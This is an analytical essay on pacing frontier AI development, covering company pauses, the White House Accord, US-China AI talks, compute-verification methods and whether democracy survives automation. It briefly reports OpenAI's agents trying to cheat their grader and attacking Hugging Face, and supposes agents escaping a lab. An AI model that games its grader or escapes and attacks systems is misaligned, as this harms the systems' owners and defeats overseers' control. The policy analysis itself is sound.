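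The government can remove the antitrust obstacle. Congress could exempt safety agreements or set the limits itself, and companies are allowed to lobby together for such a law. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can also sponsor voluntary agreements that give the companies a legal defence. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a scheme that would need this kind of help. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops some of its own work and notifies other developers, who pause related research until adequate precautions are in place. Alaga and Schuett see antitrust law as a central obstacle to the scheme. It would matter much less if a regulator required the pause, because the companies would then be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves.

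### The White House Accord

President Trump had rejected a slowdown, but on 29 September he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. As Mascellino reports, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of oversight:

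1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

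The accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The text leaves open the possibility of future laws, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

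Amodei later wrote that the accord had advocated steps similar to his own first one. That is partly true, since the accord's third layer brings in outsiders and five other companies signed it within weeks of Anthropic's commitment. But an auditor who visits once a year would satisfy that layer, whereas Amodei wants evaluators who work inside the company all the time. The accord omits his second step entirely, because it doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI. The companies and the president could agree on oversight because it did not require anyone to give up a competitive advantage.

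### The proposals of November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which Amodei said was not a response to any particular incident. The delay moves the start of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

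This is the clearest case of unilateral restraint by a leading AI company so far, because Anthropic slowed its frontier research without an accident of its own forcing it to and without a promise from anyone else. But the six-week delay was only a ninth to a seventeenth of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, eleven days after the company had raised $81 billion on the stock market. Investors seem to have thought the delay would cost the company little or even help its reputation, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

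The announcement came in Amodei's (2026) essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed a law built on five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out the tests. The law would also keep AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. Finally, it would pace the frontier by blocking the training or release of models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

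Amodei rejected a pause in the same essay, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed companies could build AI safely. His proposed law would still require a company to stop whenever it reached a threshold with inadequate safeguards. Unlike the pause he rejected, this stop would apply to one dangerous model at a time and end once the developer met the standard. If nobody could meet it, the result would be the indefinite pause that he opposes.

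OpenAI published its own proposal that day. Altman and Brockman suggested that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a lab show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits would change over time. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

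Such a limit needs a measurement, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which records how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N words, it is

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first word that really came, p₂ to the second, and so on. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.) If a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 2 × 4 × 8 × 4 = 256, and its fourth root is 4. The model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a floor below which no lab could go without permission.

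Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that changes smoothly as models improve, and evaluators can compute it on private text with little compute. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

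The last objection is the most serious. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, can make it much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. A lab at the perplexity limit could therefore use it to keep improving its models. This training also gives a model an incentive to cheat its grader, as OpenAI's agents tried to do, so a limit on perplexity alone could steer labs towards a riskier way of making progress. Such a limit might still work as one measure among several, especially if embedded evaluators could see how much compute each lab used for reinforcement learning.

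### What competitors copied

| Case | What the company gave up | Response of competitors | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Work on weapons and some surveillance | Took the contracts | Over six and a half years |
| Anthropic, 2023 | The freedom to develop without adequate safeguards, with an exception | Copied the framework | 29 months |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Public sales of its best model | No clear match | About two months |
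| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some reinforcement learning | No known match | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and testing its most capable models | No known match | Eleven days |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | An earlier start to its next training run | Too early to tell | At least six weeks |

Competitors copied the measures that were visible and easy to adopt. They published frameworks, accepted the idea of outside auditors and wrote proposals, but none is known to have stopped a training run because another company had stopped one. Amodei's account of the "race to the top" suggests why. Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. Customers and journalists can apply similar pressure. This pressure can lead a company to hire evaluators,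 but it is less likely to make one give up months of progress, because many recruits and most customers also want the best model.

There is less evidence that competitors exploited restraint than opponents of slowing down might expect. Google's competitors clearly gained from its pledge, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic suffered visibly for holding back in 2026. These pauses were too short to prove much, though. A competitor cannot build a data centre or plan a new model in eleven days, and the companies chose when to stop and for how long, so they had every reason to choose a length that would not set them back. A six-month pause would be a better test, but no leading company has tried one.

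None of these cases involved a Chinese lab, and relations between companies differ from relations between states in ways that make restraint easier in some respects and harder in others. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same engineers, answer to the same courts and can ask the same Congress to bind them both. If one falls behind, it loses customers and perhaps its independence, but it has no reason to fear an attack. The United States and China have no common government, and each may fear for its security. The spread of safety frameworks in California therefore does not show that Beijing would copy American restraint.

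Anthropic's revised policy also does not show that restraint between states must fail. Companies gave up promises partly because no one would enforce the same rules on their competitors, and antitrust law discourages them from making binding agreements with each other. Governments face no such law, and they can sign a treaty, send inspectors and withhold chips from a side that cheats. Chinese labs also sell their models abroad, so foreign buyers who insisted on safety tests could put some of the same pressure on them that recruits and customers put on Anthropic's competitors.

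## Government conduct in the United States and China in 2026

None of the company pauses tested whether China would match American restraint. The two governments' conduct in 2026 is more relevant, but the United States neither slowed down nor offered to, so China had no restraint to match or exploit. The best available clues to how China would respond are what it is building, what its officials say about the dangers of AI, and what it agreed to in talks with the United States.

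### What China is trying to build

China's main AI policy is the AI Plus plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, published in August 2025 to spread AI through factories, laboratories, shops and public services. Its targets are more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Kyle Chan, a specialist in Chinese industrial policy, has testified that artificial general intelligence is not the aim of Chinese policy.

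China's chip purchases fit Chan's reading. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they could get with a licence, while China tried to build its own supply. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years, and expected the winner to dominate, would probably want every chip it could get. But Chinese companies also smuggle chips and rent them abroad, so they want more compute than their official orders show.

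There is also evidence against Chan's reading. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's second-highest decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI, so the statement can sound like a hugely ambitious project or an industrial policy, depending on the translation. Some companies have stated their aims more clearly. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called artificial general intelligence the company's goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described artificial general intelligence as only a step towards superintelligence. Alibaba was already investing 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in AI and cloud computing over three years.

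A country can therefore end up in a race to superintelligence that its government did not plan. This is roughly what happened in America, where private labs set the goal and the White House later adopted the language. Beijing could also change its mind quickly if a Chinese lab made a breakthrough or an American lab frightened it. Chan's reading describes current policy better than it predicts what China would do two years into an American pause.

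Military AI is separate from frontier development because armed forces can use ordinary models. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined more than 2,800 AI-related Chinese military contract notices from 2023 and 2024 in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. China would almost certainly continue this work if the United States slowed frontier development, and so would the Pentagon. The claim that China will not stop is therefore true of military AI in general, but it does not show that China would race to superintelligence alone.

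If Beijing mostly wants AI in its factories and armed forces, a mutual limit on frontier training would interfere relatively little with that goal. Beijing's main objection would probably be that the limit kept China in second place.

### Chinese warnings

Chinese institutions have become more explicit about the dangers of AI. In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee published a governance framework that listed loss of control among the risks. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026).

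*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay published that month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, went much further, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

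The essay is good evidence that party members may now discuss the danger openly. It is weaker evidence about what Beijing would do, since a government that wanted America to slow down while it caught up might also publish such warnings. If a government willing to match restraint were twice as likely to allow the essay as an unwilling one, someone who gave China a 25% chance of being willing would raise that to 40%. They would still think China was more likely to be unwilling.

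The planning agency's promise matters more in practice because Chinese companies will have to obey the resulting laws. But the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Chinese AI rules also control political content. A standard that keeps chatbots from criticising the party would do nothing to prevent loss of control. The laws will be more informative if they require tests for dangerous capabilities before release, or let officials stop a training run, because those rules would burden Chinese developers.

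Beijing responded much more coolly to the American calls for a slowdown. On 14 September the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper good governance of AI. Two days later Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst and one of the experts who told Qi that both American camps wanted to contain China, said that no company would really slow down and that each wanted the others to slow down while it kept going. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade academy under China's commerce ministry, said Americans expect others to treat them as they would treat others.

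The experts in Qi's newspaper, Global Times, are reasonably suspicious, even though the paper is often confrontational and they do not make policy. Amodei's plan would preserve the American lead, and in the same letter he asked Washington to tighten chip controls and stop distillation. From Beijing, that looks like a request to accept second place and also be slowed down. Ma's prediction about companies was too cynical, because Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks in November, but that would hardly persuade a suspicious government.

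### The American answer

House Speaker Mike Johnson joined Trump in rejecting a slowdown and added that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent, who leads much of the negotiations with Beijing, differed slightly. According to Qi, he wanted labs to be accountable for what they create but also thought it important to stay ahead of China.

Before meeting Xi Jinping on 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi instead said publicly that the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

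Xi's remark casts doubt on Trump's account of the Chinese position, although it did not commit China to anything and Xi may have been less accommodating in private. American officials usually defend racing as a response to China, which implies that they would accept a limit if China kept it too. Trump has shown little interest in such a limit, which is more evidence that the game is deadlock on the American side.

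In November Bessent told CNBC that America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, AsiaOne reports. This is a reason to have better defensive AI than China, but not to run every frontier lab at full speed. Pacing could preserve the defensive advantage if the compute lead is as large as it seems.

US politics may change, because Republicans did badly in the November midterm elections and the House Democratic leader favours a slowdown. But Trump can still veto a bill, and he has said he would not allow strong regulation of superintelligence.

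### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. After the Beijing summit in May, Guo said that the two presidents had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that the United States had not yet issued a similar statement.

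American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI but achieved little, which gave reason to doubt such talks. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) acknowledged the scepticism but supported trying again, because Chinese models would soon be as good at finding software flaws as the American models of the time, and people could misuse either country's models to cause harm anywhere.

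Officials discussed AI again on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, which ran from 23 to 25 September. During the visit, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round by November, and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline.

The two governments described these agreements in different words. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also refers only to AI. The difference is harmless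 in itself, but it is a reason to be careful with anything that only one side has announced.

The agreements left out nearly everything that would restrain development, including limits on training, release and compute. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

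The channel could still prevent a disaster. If AI agents escaped from a Chinese lab and attacked American power companies, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Washington might think the Chinese state was responsible. A prompt warning from Beijing could stop Washington from retaliating. But the lab would have to notice the escape and tell its government, and Beijing would have to admit the failure to a rival. The Soviet government lied about the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk rather than make such an admission.

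On 10 November Bessent said that the two sides also expected to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing this is useful because each country gains if the other's models are safer. It commits neither country to slowing down. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls.

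Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He first referred to "any military decisions", then to not letting AI act alone in "major military actions". The second version would leave many decisions to machines, such as which targets a drone attacks in a small skirmish. As of 28 November, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

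The pledge resembles one from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new pledge covers more weapons but is harder to check. An inspector who saw an officer approve a list of targets would not know whether the officer had time to read it, and a software update could remove the approval step on the first day of a war.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured some minimum safeguards for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A consultant quoted in Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) said that both sides might start with easier subjects such as farm trade to build trust.

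China accepted each small measure in these talks and called the dialogue an "important pathway", as The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports. This conduct is consistent with a trust game, but equally consistent with a government that accepts any measure that requires no sacrifice. An offer of a limit that both sides could check would help distinguish these explanations, but neither government is known to have made one.

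### How to check a mutual limit

Most proposals for checking a limit on AI start with chips, because training a frontier model takes too many of them to hide easily. Take a run of 10²⁶ calculations, the size above which California's AI safety law applies. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second and manages perhaps 40% of that in training. The run would therefore need

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

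or about 2.9 million chip-days. To finish in 100 days, a lab would need 29,000 chips and around 40 megawatts of power, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes use.

A site that size is hard to hide from satellites, but the chips are harder to track. Even Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the compute smuggled into China, equivalent to 290,000 H100s, would be enough for ten such runs at once. An agreement would have to begin with each side declaring its existing chips, which the other side could compare with sales records and factory output. New chips are easier to track because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and their memory.

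Better algorithms also reduce the compute that training requires. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount needed for a language model to reach a given level of ability halved about every eight months. At that rate, a lab could match the 10²⁶ run two years later with an eighth of the compute, or about 3,600 chips. A fixed limit would therefore allow increasingly capable models, and lowering it to prevent this would bring smaller sites within its scope.

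Inspectors can deal with declared chips fairly cheaply by checking a random sample of the work. If a secret project takes up 5% of the chips' time and inspectors check 60 random slices of it, their chance of picking at least one slice from the project is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

To check a slice, they need to know what the chips were really doing. One method, which Yonadav Shavit described in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), works like this:

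1. During training, the lab regularly saves a copy of the model and records the data it used.
2. It gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, so that it cannot change the copies later.
3. The inspectors choose a stretch of training at random and repeat it on a computer that both sides trust.
4. If the result does not match the next saved copy, the lab has to explain why.

The trusted computer would hold the lab's most valuable secrets, so both countries' spies would try to break into it. Repeating the work on different chips produces small numerical differences, so inspectors would have to decide how close a match to accept. Sampling declared chips cannot catch a project that runs entirely on undeclared ones.

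| Method | Possible with today's tools | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Tracking new chips from the factory | Smuggled and undeclared chips |
| Watching data centres | Finding large sites and estimating their power | Small sites, and what the chips are doing |
| Inspectors | Counting chips on site and interviewing staff | Checking the work without exposing secrets |
| Reports of training runs | Requiring developers to declare large runs | Detecting false or missing reports |

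Reporting requirements are the easiest part to introduce. The EU already requires developers to notify it about models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The United States had a reporting rule for the largest training runs under Biden, but Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025. He could restore the rule without any agreement with China.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues concluded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that countries could eventually verify compliance by combining six largely independent methods. One uses security features inside AI chips, two attach separate monitoring devices to the chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. To cheat undetected, a country would have to defeat all six, but engineers have yet to build or seriously test many of the devices. Harack and colleagues were somewhat more hopeful in *Verification for International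 AI Governance* (2025). Even assuming that states would try hard to cheat, they found that many agreements looked verifiable without speculative new technology if governments prepared in advance.

Imperfect checks can deter cheating, as Gan's model showed. How much inspectors would need to see depends on the kind of limit. Under pacing, labs would still run huge data centres for customers and could hide forbidden training there. A complete stop would be easier to check at large sites, but inspectors would have to check small ones too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt, proposed in 2025 that governments monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, the number held by two ordinary servers.

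The United States and China could agree today to declare their largest data centres and training runs, and could catch crude violations. They could not yet reliably enforce a strict limit on superintelligence research, and a country that began preparing only once it wanted such a limit would have to wait for the monitoring equipment. Washington could shorten that delay without slowing AI development by testing monitoring devices in American data centres.

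### Democracies without a frontier lab

Most democracies have no company that could build superintelligence first, so they have less reason to see AI as a race. In the terms of Abraham and colleagues' model, a country with no chance of winning the prize would still bear the added risk of a race, so it would prefer that the United States and China both slow down, unless it cared a great deal about which of them won.

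Some other governments care whether the United States or China leads in AI. Taiwan and Japan could lose much of their security if China overtook the United States, so they may support American efforts to stay ahead even though they cannot win the race themselves. Brazil and South Africa have less at stake and may worry more about depending on foreign models, whether American or Chinese. They may see cheap Chinese models that they can run on their own computers as a safeguard. European governments are somewhere in between, since they rely on American protection but distrust American technology companies.

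The Netherlands and Japan can use their chipmaking equipment as leverage. If companies break the EU's rules, the EU can fine them or keep their models off its market. Such measures would affect both American and Chinese developers, which makes them easier to defend as safety rules than as moves in a race.

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it. Google and Meta did not sign either.

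A signatory company could keep all these promises without delaying any model. The alerts may prove the most useful part, because the countries that signed would otherwise have to rely on the US or Chinese government to tell them about an incident. But the Paris Call cannot oblige Chinese labs, or American labs that did not sign, to report anything.

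## History and statistics on why democracies prevailed

The case for racing assumes that democracies can keep their leading place in the world if they stay ahead in AI. They have not held that place for long. The world had only 36 democracies in 1975. By the end of 2025 it had 87, alongside 92 autocracies, according to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). The figures come from V-Dem, a project that combines ratings from thousands of country experts. Twenty-one countries are so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that the true number of democracies could be from 74 to 95.

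Only 26% of people live in a democracy, down from 50% in 2005, partly because V-Dem now counts India as an autocracy. But democracies still produce more than half of the world's output at market exchange rates. Their dominance therefore depends on a minority of people being unusually productive, and AI could change who is productive.

The position of democracies was weakening before AI mattered much. V-Dem's average level of liberal democracy, weighted by the size of each country's economy, has fallen by more than 36% since 2000, to its lowest in over 50 years. A fall in the American score explains the sharp drop in the latest year.

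Scholars disagree about how alarming the current wave of democratic backsliding is. *Is democracy in danger?* (2021) found that the share of democracies was near its all-time high, that countries were backsliding at a normal rate, and that the risk of a breakdown in the United States was extremely low. Four years later, V-Dem stopped classing the United States as a liberal democracy. V-Dem's founder, Staffan Lindberg, considers the present wave slower and less violent than those of the twentieth century, according to Re: Russia. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng found in 2024 that objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections, had declined much less than experts' ratings.

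### A two-century exception

*Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel, 2021) argues from history and economics that modern democracy could be a passing phase. States first appeared about 5,000 years ago, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the past two centuries. A few small states had assemblies or elections, most famously in ancient Greece, but they tended to lose these institutions as they grew or came under the influence of larger states.

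Two centuries is too short a time to show that a trend will last. Greek democracy survived for about that long, as did European witch-hunting, which increased sharply early in the sixteenth century and had nearly vanished by the early eighteenth.

Democracy may fade as other cultural waves have if its rise was mostly cultural, but if the cause was economic, its future depends on whether that cause lasts. Industrialisation is the leading candidate for an economic cause, since it began at about the same time and industrial countries are more often democratic. It made the work and cooperation of ordinary people more valuable to elites, and full automation would make that work and cooperation nearly worthless. Garfinkel pictures the present as a valley between industrialisation and automation, where conditions happen to suit democracy.

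He first gave an 80% chance that a much smaller share of people will live in democracies in a thousand years, then lowered it to 65%, a figure he called mostly made up. The estimate assumes that people still govern themselves by then. It is based mainly on how rare democracy has been, and less on the theory about automation.

How rare democracy has been depends on what one counts. In *David Stasavage on Early Democracy and its Decline* (Democracy Paradox, 2021), the political scientist says that early forms of democracy arose independently in many kinds of societies, including the Huron of North America. Rulers in these societies had to consult other people, though there were no modern elections. Some anthropologists add that hunter-gatherers lived without rulers for most of human existence, though others think many such groups were quite unequal. Counting only industrial states leaves just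 two centuries of history, and democracy spread during most of that time.

The historical average is therefore a poor guide, and the causes matter more. In Stasavage's account, early democracy died out as states grew, as rulers found new ways to monitor what people produced, and as people found it harder to move away. AI would give rulers a far better way to monitor people than any they have had before.

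### Why elites shared power

The best-known economic theory of democratization holds that elites extended the vote because they feared revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that nineteenth-century elites couldn't just buy off poorer people with money, because nobody could trust them to keep paying once the danger had passed. Extending the vote made the promise to keep paying believable, because the new voters could set taxes themselves.

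As an invented example, suppose ordinary people would gain 6 a year from a revolution, after its costs, but can organise one in only one year out of five. If the elite offers them 10 in each year when they could revolt and nothing in the others, they average only 2 a year, which is less than a revolution would bring, so they revolt. If the elite instead offers them the vote, and this would bring them 8 every year, they accept it. But if AI-equipped police cut the expected gain from a revolution to 1, handouts averaging 2 a year are enough to prevent one, and the elite has no need to share power.

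The revolutions of 1848 fit the theory. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* recounts that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands all introduced democratic reforms after uprisings in France and parts of Germany. But it also notes that many large demonstrations brought no obvious reform, so the threat of revolt cannot be the only cause.

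Industrialisation may also have made democracy less frightening to the rich. Land is easy to divide among peasants, whereas a factory is hard to split up and its owner can build the next one elsewhere. Industrialists also benefited from some of what voters wanted, such as schools that trained their workers. Automation could undo this as well. If most people lived on welfare payments and a few lived on investments, voters might demand much more redistribution, and the owners would get nothing back from it. But Garfinkel notes that an automated economy might be so rich that its owners would hardly miss the wealth that was redistributed.

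The political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels instead argue that democracy arose mainly because a new class of rich people wanted protection from the ruler. If they are right, automation might do less harm to courts and parliaments than to voting rights. The owners of AI companies would still want laws that stopped a president from seizing their property, but they would have less reason to care whether everyone else could vote.

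### Soldiers, taxpayers and police

Governments have also needed people to fight for them. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30 in 1918, after a war that had required millions of soldiers and munitions workers. America lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam. But Prussia and the Soviet Union raised mass armies without becoming democracies.

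Most democracies have since given up mass armies, a partial test of what happens when a state stops needing its citizens. America ended conscription in 1973, most of Europe did the same after the Cold War, and their citizens kept the vote. This is encouraging, but these governments no longer needed their citizens only as soldiers, and still needed them as workers and taxpayers. AI could remove the need for them in all three roles within a fairly short time.

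The tax argument is that a government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has to keep them productive and reasonably willing to pay. More than four-fifths of American federal revenue comes from income and payroll taxes, mostly on wages. If AI did most of the work, the government could collect its revenue from a few companies instead.

States that live off oil are the nearest existing comparison. Their governments can do without taxing most citizens and use oil revenue to buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters were less democratic than otherwise similar countries. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that more oil did not make them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen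 replied that the effect appeared only after governments took control of oil revenue from foreign companies in the 1970s.

If Ross and Andersen are right, a lot depends on who collects the income from AI. A state that owned the data centres would resemble a modern oil state. One that taxed private AI companies would depend on those companies, which might then have more influence over it than voters did. Norway offers some hope, because it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, while Saudi Arabia has never been a democracy. Oil may therefore do more to keep an autocracy in place than to bring down a democracy.

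Autocrats have needed people to carry out crackdowns, and they can never be sure those people will obey. Anthropic fears AI may remove that need. Refusals have sometimes stopped a crackdown, but they are an unreliable check on power. During the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but other commanders obeyed and the army killed hundreds of people or more.

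Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns against governments or occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Non-violent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent ones. Defections by security forces greatly improved the odds. Chenoweth later found that the success rate of non-violent campaigns had fallen below 34% in the 2010s. AI is unlikely to explain much of that decline, since governments had already learned other ways to wear protesters down. Machines that monitored crowds and used force without hesitation would make defections even rarer and make it easier for a leader to seize power.

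### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) combines these mechanisms into a general argument that does not require a coup, a rebellious AI or a sudden jump in ability. People influence the economy, the state and culture deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also because none of the three can function without them. Wages have made up around 60% of American output for over a century, so an economy that starved its workers would soon stop producing.

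AI could weaken both kinds of influence. Striking gives workers no leverage if machines can do the work, and people without wages have little to spend. The losses would also reinforce each other, because a company that replaced its workers would have more money for lobbying and could use it to block laws protecting those workers.

Competition would make all this hard to resist. A firm that insisted on human decisions could lose to one that did not, and a government that kept people in command of its army might fear falling behind a rival. In the race between America and China, this pressure would come from the rivalry itself, so it would continue whichever country was ahead.

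In the milder outcome, politicians would rely on AI to write and explain the laws, and few citizens could follow or challenge the result. This might still look like success, because crime would fall, public services would improve, and elections would still take place. In the worst case, people would lose the means to feed themselves. Kulveit and colleagues add that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent this.

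*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a similar one for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. The objection is reasonable, because most Americans already say that AI is developing too quickly, and if it began to take many of their jobs, they might elect a government that slowed it down while their votes still counted. The account is strongest if the change is too slow to alarm people or too fast for them to organise.

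### Why democracy might survive anyway

Institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. *Why Democracies Survive* examined evidence from 1920 to 2019 and found that democracies survived a period of backsliding more often than they broke down. Party competition and wealth both helped. But most of these countries got their wealth from their citizens' work. Wealth may not help democracy survive in a country where it comes from machines, since oil wealth has not had the same effect.

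A more recent test came in South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to parliament. Crowds gathered, legislators climbed fences to get in, and within hours parliament voted to lift the decree. Democratic values clearly mattered, because the public and many members of Yoon's own party opposed him. It also helped that many soldiers were reluctant to use force, since a robotic unit might have secured the building before the vote.

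A country could also give everyone a share in the machines. Norway has put its oil revenue into a public fund worth around $2 trillion, and Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its own oil fund since 1982. But since 2016, Alaska's politicians have paid less than the traditional formula requires. A dividend is a promise of future transfers, and Acemoglu and Robinson argued that such promises are safe only if the people who receive them can punish a government for breaking them. Shares that people owned personally would be harder to take away than a yearly payment, but their owners would still depend on courts that the government obeyed.

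Citizens can also use AI to help them read a budget, draft a legal complaint or organise a campaign, all of which used to require money or expertise. Earlier research found that social media and mobile internet helped protest movements and populist parties in many countries, so new technology does not always favour governments. But a government also controls the police, the cameras and much of the data. AI probably helps citizens most where they already have free courts and a free press.

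### Evidence from surveillance technology

The best statistical evidence on AI and autocracy comes from research on facial recognition. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matches 9,267 reports of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records. It identifies 28,023 contracts between facial-recognition firms and police or other security agencies.

When unrest in a prefecture (a unit below the province) rose by one standard deviation, local governments' security agencies increased their purchases of the technology by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest, which suggests that officials were reacting to it.

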